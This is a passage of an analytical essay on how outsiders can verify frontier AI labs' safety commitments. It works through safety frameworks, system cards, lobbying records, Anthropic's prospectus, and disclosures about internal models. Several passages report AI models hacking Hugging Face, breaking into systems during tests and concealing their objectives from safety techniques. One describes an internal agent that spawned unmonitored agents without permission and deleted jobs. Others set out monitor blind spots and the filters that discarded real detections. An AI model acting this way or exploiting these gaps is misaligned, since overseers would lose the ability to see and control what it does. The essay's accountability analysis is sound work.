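If this account is accurate, OpenAI was willing to accept a delay of weeks and what it called great cost, but the account is much weaker evidence that the company would accept a delay of a year. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that the company was rewriting the policy just as its models approached or reached the policy's thresholds, so anyone relying on the first part of the claim would need to check it again. Anthropic's November delay was an even weaker test of willingness to bear a cost, since Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

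In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. If a lab announces a rule beforehand, outsiders can check whether it follows the rule. They can't do this when the lab improvises a pause, because no rule required it.

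Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider is 95% sure that a lab's policy contains the promise. Given that, they think it 80% likely that the lab will test honestly, then 70% likely that the right people would order a halt, and then 40% likely that the executives would go through with it at great cost. The chance that all four parts hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 21%. Becoming certain about the policy would raise this only to 22%, whereas a costly trial that raised the last figure to 60% would bring it to 32%.

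### Grading other conditions

The table below applies the procedure to thirteen conditions. The grades are for the claims as worded, and changing a few words would change some grades. "Partly public" means that some parts of a claim are public and others depend on access.

| Claim about the lab | Grade | Record that would exist if it were true | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes safety test results with every major release | Public | Dated releases and test reports | The lab's website, users, web archives |
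| It publishes safety research that others can use | Public | Papers, code and data | Anyone |
| It lobbies for the rules it supports in public | Partly public | Lobbying filings and open letters; notes of private meetings | Government registers; the lab and officials |
| Its political spending favours the same rules | Partly public | Election filings; accounts of groups that need not name their donors | Election authorities; the groups |
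| Its safety framework still contains last year's commitments | Public | Current and past versions of the text | The lab's website, web archives |
| It spends a fifth of its computing power on safety | Access-dependent | Usage logs and budgets | The lab, its cloud suppliers |
| It tests new models before its own staff use them widely | Access-dependent | Dated test results and access logs | The lab |
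| It has no unreleased model far more capable than its public ones | Access-dependent | A full list of trained models, with test results | The lab, perhaps contracted evaluators |
| Its security would stop most state-backed thieves | Access-dependent | Reports by hired attackers, incident logs | The lab, the testers |
| Its board has delayed a release on safety grounds | Access-dependent | Minutes and board papers | The lab, its directors |
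| It would stop at great cost | Unconfirmable until tried | None until the occasion arises | Nobody yet |
| Its leaders care more about safety than profit | Unconfirmable | None that would settle it | Nobody |
| Its rivals would have moved as fast without it | Unconfirmable | None that would settle it | Nobody |

The claim about rivals is harder to confirm than it may seem, though there is some relevant evidence. Amodei argues that Anthropic raises standards at other companies. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can look up which labs adopted a practice and when. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. A rival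 would then hear that the practice had attracted someone even if it had not. Even if every recruit told the truth, this evidence would not establish how fast rivals would have built their models if Anthropic had never existed.

### When a law or contract changes the grade

The grades depend partly on what labs have to disclose. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. So a reader can check whether a framework defines these tiers as well as whether it exists, because a missing tier may itself be a breach.

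These rules may not cover everything a lab has promised. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework kept practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. An outsider therefore has to check which document contains a promise, because a lab can usually drop a voluntary promise more easily than one required by law.

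Claims about computing power are harder to check. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that at least one lab measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use a set percentage of their computing power for safety research and another to serve outside customers. A regulator would then need usage figures and could publish them.

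But a rule like this would have to define safety research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The company could count this as safety work or as an ordinary part of running powerful models. If the rule did not specify which, a lab could raise its reported share without doing anything new.

Contracts can also change a grade. Anthropic's policy allows external reviewers to publish their concerns about its risk reports as long as they leave out confidential details, such as a model's size and cost. When a reviewer does publish, the public can read a judgement it could not have reached alone, though it still has to trust the reviewer about the evidence. A stricter contract would require reviewers to keep their judgement confidential too.

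A lab can also reduce access. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the information is highly sensitive and that the company has grown a great deal. These reasons are sensible, but the change means fewer people could notice if the public version were misleading.

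Brundage points out that information showing that a lab is harmless may also expose its trade secrets, its security or other people's private data. A neutral auditor can vouch for a claim without publishing all the evidence, and a law requiring every company to disclose the same thing ensures that no company loses out by going first. Neither an auditor nor such a law would let outsiders confirm a lab's motives or what its rivals would have done without it.

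### Rewording a condition until it no longer matters

People who split a condition into parts may keep only the parts that are easy to check. "The lab will stop if its models become too dangerous" can turn into "the lab has published conditions for stopping". In December 2025, METR counted eight companies that had published such conditions. Less than three months later, one of them, Anthropic, had replaced its conditions with much weaker ones. METR's count was accurate when it was made, but it would have been a poor guide to which companies were willing to stop.

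Labs can have this problem with their own goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the target of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. The target covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met it on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

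This is a clear goal, with an actor, a date and a test. Anthropic also hoped the work would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers, but beating several hundred bounty hunters does not establish that it can. Anthropic also made the comparison itself. The result is therefore evidence for a small part of the claim that its safeguards would withstand a hostile government.

Rewording can also improve a condition. Anthropic has twice revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it says has "proven difficult to operationalize". One of the threshold's two tests requires that AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, and that automation plausibly explains the change. In July 2026 the company clarified that a model would not meet this test if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold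 is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend is a reason to expect the trend to continue.

An outsider can judge a change like this by asking whether what people feared could still happen if the new claim were true. If it could, they should keep the original condition on the list, even if it is graded unconfirmable. Suppose AI systems come to do most of Anthropic's research, but a chip shortage keeps overall progress steady. The revised test would not be met, which might satisfy someone who mainly feared a sudden acceleration, but not someone who feared that people would stop understanding how the company builds its models.

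## Reading releases, research, lobbying and company filings

Labs write most of the documents that outsiders can read about them and choose much of what goes into them, so outsiders can rarely conclude much from one document alone. They learn more by comparing two that a lab wrote for different purposes, such as a safety report and the policy behind it, or an essay for the public and a prospectus for investors. They can spot contradictions between the two without inside access.

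### Releases and system cards

When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the lab tested it and which safeguards it added. Anyone with an account can test some of a card's claims. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that users could decide for each project which websites the model may visit. A user who blocks a site and then sees the model open it has disproved this claim. The card also describes the model's safety training, but users can see only some of that training's effects.

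A more useful check is to compare the card with the lab's safety framework. An outsider needs the version in force on the day of release, the risk rating the lab gave the model, and the safeguards the framework requires at that rating. They can then look for each safeguard in the card. If one is missing, they should look for the lab's reason and the date the lab first gave it.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made this kind of comparison within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. Since January, when California's Senate Bill 53 came into force, a large developer could be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading people about its compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the model as the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could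 fully automate cyberattacks, but said it was taking a precautionary approach.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released a model without the special safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

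OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It read its framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

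Part of this dispute is about what the framework meant, which anyone can judge by reading the text. OpenAI's position is weaker here because it published its clarification only when it needed to rely on it. The rest is about what the model could do. OpenAI relied on stand-in tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. That is a reason for doubt, but an outsider would need the test results to assess the model's autonomy much further, and even those might not settle the matter.

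The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation, so people who build a case from public documents may never learn whether an official has looked at it. In this case, they did get OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule on the record. If OpenAI later releases a model with a high cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy, they can check for the safeguards without arguing again about what the rule means.

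That works only while the rule stays the same. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law sets a low standard because a company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Comparing versions of a framework

Because labs can change their frameworks, outsiders need to keep the old versions. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping a public list of the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, many with a redline (a copy that marks every change). The three revisions that followed version 3.0 between February and the end of May 2026 each had a redline. Version 3.0 itself had changed far more but had no redline on the list, so outsiders had to compare it with the previous version themselves or rely on someone who had.

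Outsiders can learn a good deal about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy from its contents page alone. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of safety goals and rules for publishing risk reports. The capability levels that once organised the policy are now covered in an appendix of notes, and another appendix contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do.

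The comparison also shows the wording of the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped. According to PC Gamer, an early version said that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's announcement presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Someone who read only the announcement's introduction would have had little idea that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

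The change to the text is undisputed, but people interpret it very differently. Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to labs' safety commitments. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

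Outsiders can't settle which side is right by reading the texts, because the texts don't show how Anthropic would have behaved under the old promise. The texts show which promises outsiders can still hold the company to, but they are a less reliable guide to its conduct, since a lab may do more than its policy requires. For example, Anthropic announced a delay in November, after it had dropped the old pause commitment.

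Outsiders should also compare documents that are in force at the same time. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of criticisms of Anthropic that Calvin published in October 2026. One was that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker framework for complying with the law. Calvin said this framework contained nothing binding on internal deployment, the company's use of its own models. California now requires large developers to report on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended both the second framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. They may be, but a lab with two frameworks can cite the stricter one when describing its safety work and the looser one when accused of a breach.

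### Published safety research

Anyone can count a lab's safety papers, read them and see whether other researchers build on them. Outsiders can repeat an experiment if the paper comes with code and anyone can download the model it used. If the model is unreleased, they mostly have to take the results on trust.

A list of papers doesn't show how much a lab spends on safety compared with making its models more capable. Suppose two labs each have a hundred safety researchers and publish forty safety papers a year, but one lab has 300 researchers in total and the other has 3,000. Their lists could look identical, although a third of the first lab's researchers work on safety and only about 3% of the second's do. To compare these shares, an outsider would need staff numbers or budgets, based on a definition of safety research that both labs followed.

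The list also doesn't show what a lab chose not to publish. Most people would approve of a lab withholding a finding that would help someone make a weapon, but a lab might also withhold evidence that its best-selling model deceives customers. Tyre's list allows labs to hold back information they think would do harm. Outsiders usually don't know that a paper has been withheld, or why.

The number of papers is also becoming a worse measure of effort. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab in this position could double its output without reassigning any staff or caring more about safety.

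Papers are better evidence of what a lab knew and when. If a lab's researchers describe a way to bypass a safeguard in March, and the lab relies on the same safeguard in a system card in June, readers can ask what it did in between. The lab may have a good answer, but it can't claim it hadn't been told about the weakness.

### Lobbying reports and political donations

A lab that supports regulation in public might oppose it in private, so many people check lobbying records. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists in Washington file reports every three months. They give their total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they approached, and their lobbyists' names.

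Labs don't have to disclose in their lobbying reports whether they supported or opposed a bill, how much they spent on each bill, which officials they met or what documents they handed over. An outsider can learn from the reports that a lab took an interest in a bill during a given quarter, but has to look elsewhere for the lab's position.

Lobbying totals are hard to compare because companies can choose between accounting methods. One method counts only federal lobbying, while another also includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports of what each client paid them, so adding these to the client's own total may count the same money twice. Readers also can't tell from the size of a total whether the lab wanted stricter or looser rules.

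OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the resulting law should go further (Fortune, 2026). A disclosure that gave only the bill's number and the amount spent would look the same for both campaigns, so outsiders also need to know the company's position.

The LinkedIn post made OpenAI's new position public but left the motive open to debate. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The request might also reassure regulators and investors after the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. Protecting its lead would be a less convincing motive if the new rules kept the law's existing threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, because most newcomers would then be exempt.

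Records of political donations have different gaps. Companies can't give their own money to candidates for federal office, but they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign independently of the candidates and must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Some non-profits that also campaign generally don't have to name theirs, so when one of them gives to a super PAC, the public may see only the non-profit's name. A lab's name on a group's donor list is therefore good evidence that the lab paid for the group's campaigns, but finding no donations is much weaker evidence that the lab stayed out of politics.

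Executives' personal donations appear under the executives' own names, usually with their employer's name. They may reveal a lot about an executive's politics, but counting them as the lab's spending requires evidence that the executive was acting for the company.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

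Under the bill, independent evaluators would have periodically examined the labs and their models. The labs could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but he still doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden state laws. Within days, Anthropic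 said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthropic did not deny that the draft was its own. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said policymakers had wanted to know what those proposals would look like as a bill, and his team had shared the draft with a few offices. He said it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as coordinated pacing were too new to write into legislation.

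Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that the bill a company circulates is the one it is asking for and may fall short of its ideal. But he inferred that Anthropic was content with a compromise he found unacceptable. Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

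The leak is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff offered Congress these terms, but weaker evidence that its leaders wanted weak regulation. If Amodei had not read the draft, he is very unlikely to have chosen its thresholds, though outsiders could reasonably worry about how closely he supervises the company's lobbying. Careless supervision may be nearly as bad as bad faith for someone deciding how much to rely on Anthropic's policy work, because members of Congress would have received the same draft either way.

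Lobbying reports would not have revealed any of this. Anthropic's quarterly report would have been complete if it had just listed AI safety legislation among its issues. Other labs may have given Congress drafts that nobody leaked, so we can't conclude that Anthropic asks for weaker rules than its rivals do. A lab could let outsiders check its lobbying by publishing any bill text when it gives the text to legislators.

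### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, nearly five months after the company submitted its confidential draft.

Investors who sue over a misleading blog post usually have to show that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless. The Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about registration statements. It lets people who bought the shares sue the company without proving intent if, when the statement took effect, it contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out an important fact. The directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay unless they can show that they investigated properly,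 so they have a financial reason to check what the company has written.

This protection has limits. "Important" means important to an investor, and investors may not care about a risk that falls mostly on other people. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus, and claiming that it does is a crime. Anthropic also stated on the front of the October version that the document was incomplete and might change.

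The law treats opinions more leniently than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" therefore risks liability mainly if its leaders did not believe it, or if they left out facts that made the statement misleading. Investors would probably need internal documents to prove what the leaders believed, and they might get those only by suing.

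Investors sue far more often over hidden bad news than over excessive warnings, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. A frightening passage in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of a company's concern than it might seem.

Anthropic's warnings are unusual. Nolan reports that about 94 of roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology itself. The company warned that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine its research or escape its controls. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. But a lab that cared only about money would also have had legal reasons to publish much of this.

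One passage is more informative because it describes something that had already happened. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Outsiders can compare this with the company's system cards. If Anthropic expressed growing confidence in the same measurements in a later card, it would need to explain what had improved.

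Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Readers who compare the filing with other companies' will probably agree with Nolan that it is startling, but they may side with Mowshowitz if they compare it with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

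Mowshowitz also found passages about whether Anthropic would slow down. By his reading, the company will bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee) whatever its rivals do, but will adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. Its core business plan is for AI to take over the work of improving AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. These passages count heavily against the hope that Anthropic would pause alone, because the company wrote them for people who could sue it for misdescribing its plans.

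### What Anthropic's filing revealed about spending and control

Journalists took different totals from the filing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a higher figure and reported that the company planned to set up its own data centres. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Before using any of these numbers, a reader should check the filing to see what the number covers and whether Anthropic can cancel any of the spending.

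Whichever figure is right, the commitments are very large compared with the company's resources. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $800 billion would be nearly twelve years of revenue, although revenue had grown by 45% in three months. The commitments make a long pause more expensive, because Anthropic would probably still owe much of the money while its sales suffered.

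Calvin had already cited $500 billion of computing deals as one reason to doubt Anthropic. Amodei answered that the deals were ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. That is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but the pause would still be just as expensive.

Outsiders can't make the same calculation for every lab. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has published audited accounts for years, but these accounts cover the whole group and give much less detail about the lab.

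The filing also answered questions about who controls Anthropic. Less than three weeks earlier, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had tried to work this out from the company's certificate of incorporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose four of the seven directors. But the trust's governing agreement was not public, so loops could only presume that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

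According to the filing, the trust will keep the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors after the share sale. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The company's seven co-founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary shareholders will be unable to outvote them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly from its choice of directors.

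The trust comes closer than a board elected by shareholders would to meeting Tyre's condition that people with no financial stake decide whether to pause. But Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Those who own shares could lose a great deal in a pause.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust chooses most of its board. This status exempts Anthropic from some of the exchange's usual rules, including one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

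## Finding out what happens inside: internal use, unreleased models and board decisions

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus can learn who chooses the company's directors, but not what the directors decide. They also know little about Anthropic's unreleased models and how the company uses them. Outsiders know the least about a lab's board decisions, unreleased models and internal use, which probably matter most for catastrophic risk.

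A model can do research, write code and produce training data for its successors before anyone outside the lab knows it exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised internal model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models. Users of a released model would have a chance to notice such flaws, but an internal model has no customers, and labs usually write system cards only for models they release. A lab's board could order the model's work to stop, but it has no reason to announce a decision to let the work continue.

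Outsiders sometimes learn of an unreleased model by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported in March 2026 that a data leak had revealed a model more capable than any Anthropic had released. The company then confirmed that it was already testing the model with some customers.

### Model 2

Five months later, outsiders learned of another unreleased model because Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. On that date, the company's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of "many different exploratory versions" that it trains without intending to release them. Staff nevertheless used it heavily, along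 with the flagship Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself.

Anthropic published two measurements of how far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the first came from CoBench, a test built from 449 real research problems at the company. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its entire technical staff would score at least 85%. The second was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead on this index, with a wide margin of error.

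People drew different conclusions from these figures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculated that 1.5 points was about a month of progress but guessed that this estimate was too low, because Anthropic might not have given an internal research model many general skills. He presumed that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. A commenter replied that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had a strong incentive to keep excitement high, so its modest description probably meant the model was a disappointment. Lü thought that revealing a stronger model just before the share sale helped Anthropic show investors it was still ahead.

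The commenter's interpretation seems better supported than Mowshowitz's. Anthropic wrote that Model 2 was a smaller jump than an earlier one between two of its models, which a company talking up its technology would be unlikely to volunteer. But CoBench is a strange measure of general progress, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. An outsider can be fairly confident that Model 2 was better at Anthropic's own research, but much less confident about anything else.

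Anthropic had trouble measuring the model too. Axios quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning, and the company judged that AI had noticeably sped up its research but had not yet reached that threshold. METR had access to extensive non-public data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

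### How Anthropic watches its own models

The August report also described internal monitoring in detail. One automated monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads what the models produce for most internal users when the models have reasoned at length. Another, running on Opus 4.8, covers the most common coding tools and reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a model might do something with real consequences. Filters then remove likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records each week.

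According to Mowshowitz, the filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also threw out most of the real problems the monitors had caught. Anthropic conceded that the system missed some agentic work in ways a model might be able to predict, and that there were simple ways to switch it off. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes extending the company's monitoring to most internal agentic use.

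These admissions make Anthropic's account more believable, because a company inventing a reassuring story would probably have left them out. They also make a lack of reported incidents less reassuring to outsiders. In one case, an employee whose AI use was exempt from monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran unmonitored and without asking permission. Staff noticed only because the original agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. If it had done something less disruptive, even an outsider with full access to the monitoring records might have found nothing.

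In another failure, between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters against biological weapons for about 50,000 outside contractors, who had some 133 million exchanges with the models. Lü reports that the same setting turned off logging, so normal monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described the failure as more serious than either the existence of Model 2 or Anthropic's raised estimate of misalignment risk. Comparing labs' figures for internal use therefore requires knowing whom each lab counts as internal.

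### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the report. In an earlier risk report, on Mythos Preview, it gave two reasons for such redactions: the text might help people misuse its models, or it might reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both are reasonable, but the second depends on Anthropic's own view of what would benefit the public. The company said it would ask the internal and external reviewers who saw the full text whether the redactions were appropriate.

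Outsiders can sometimes tell roughly where a report has been redacted. Anthropic had Claude review the August assessment and published the result. Mowshowitz gathered from the review that Anthropic had entirely removed something from the section on how well its monitoring performs. A detailed list of blind spots would help a model or a thief avoid detection, which is a good reason to withhold it. But Anthropic would have had an equally strong reason to redact the passage if the monitoring had performed very badly, and the public version would look the same.

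Anthropic also described the safety failures in the report as a representative sample. Mowshowitz considered the report modestly good news if these were a large share of the failures of similar size, and bad news if there were many more. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing the total number of such failures.

Members of Congress have also had trouble getting totals. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office said the company had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs would be a low rate if the review covered everything, but outsiders can infer little from it about any tests the review left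 out.

### What labs could disclose

Anthropic decided for itself what to tell the public about Model 2. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard list of questions for labs to answer, so that outsiders could compare labs and notice when one skipped an answer. They count a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Otherwise, a lab could avoid reporting on its most important research tool by also selling it.

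On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues would ask a lab what share of its internal computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones. A model can often do more with more computing power, so a rising share might indicate that internal systems are becoming stronger or that the lab is automating its research. Labs have reason to keep the share secret, because it reveals their strategy and might prompt rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a rounded or indexed figure and giving the details confidentially to regulators or evaluators. They point out that Anthropic has already published a comparable summary, an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview.

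They would also ask for benchmark scores, but concede that the strongest models may score near the maximum on the relevant tests. The saturated tests in Anthropic's August report suggest that these scores will soon be less useful to outsiders than information about how labs use the models.

Among their questions about usage, Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to a lab's training process a human expert reviews. If the answer were 5%, a flawed model could alter a great deal before anyone noticed. Without a published percentage, Mowshowitz had to infer from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's code reviews. A lab might fear that publishing the figure would expose how its research works or attract criticism for leaving so much to machines. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public a general description and trusted third parties the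 precise figures. They admit that this can't fully protect a lab's reputation, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

They also want to know how a lab has tested its safeguards, for example whether its staff have tried to get a model to fool the monitors consistently. This helps an outsider decide how far to trust a clean record. Labs have a stronger reason for secrecy here, because thieves and misaligned models could both learn from a description of the weak points. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the training meant to make a model behave well, which a lab can usually describe safely, from the safeguards meant to catch it when it doesn't. They would have the lab publish a redacted account of the safeguards and send the full documents to evaluators through secure channels.

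Their governance questions include who has access to internal models and which uses the lab prohibits. An outsider could use the answers to judge how easily a few insiders might misuse a powerful system. Labs may not want to reveal that their rules are weak, and a duty to publish could discourage them from examining those rules closely. A lab might also use a rival's weaker rules as an excuse for keeping its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting third parties keep their reviews confidential, which may make labs more open with the reviewers. But the public may then learn only that a review took place.

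They would have labs report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Reports tied to product launches would miss a model like Model 2, which was never launched.

The proposal's main weakness, which it acknowledges, is that outsiders can't easily verify what a lab reports about systems they have never seen. The proposal argues that labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement could be used against them if the truth came out later. This deterrent is weakest for facts that are unlikely to come out, such as the share of changes that experts reviewed properly rather than just approved. Disclosure is still worth having, because a lab takes a bigger risk by giving a precise false answer than by saying nothing.

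### What the law requires and who receives it

Laws in California and New York and a European code now address some of the same issues, but most of the information about internal use goes to officials, not the public.

| Rule | What a lab reports about internal use | Who receives it | What the public sees | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: framework | How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Everyone | The framework, possibly with redactions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
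| SB 53: risk summaries | Summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, unless the lab publishes them | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework and confidential quarterly summaries | The public gets the framework, a state office the summaries | The framework | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
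| EU Code of Practice | How it has used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to deal with serious risks | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

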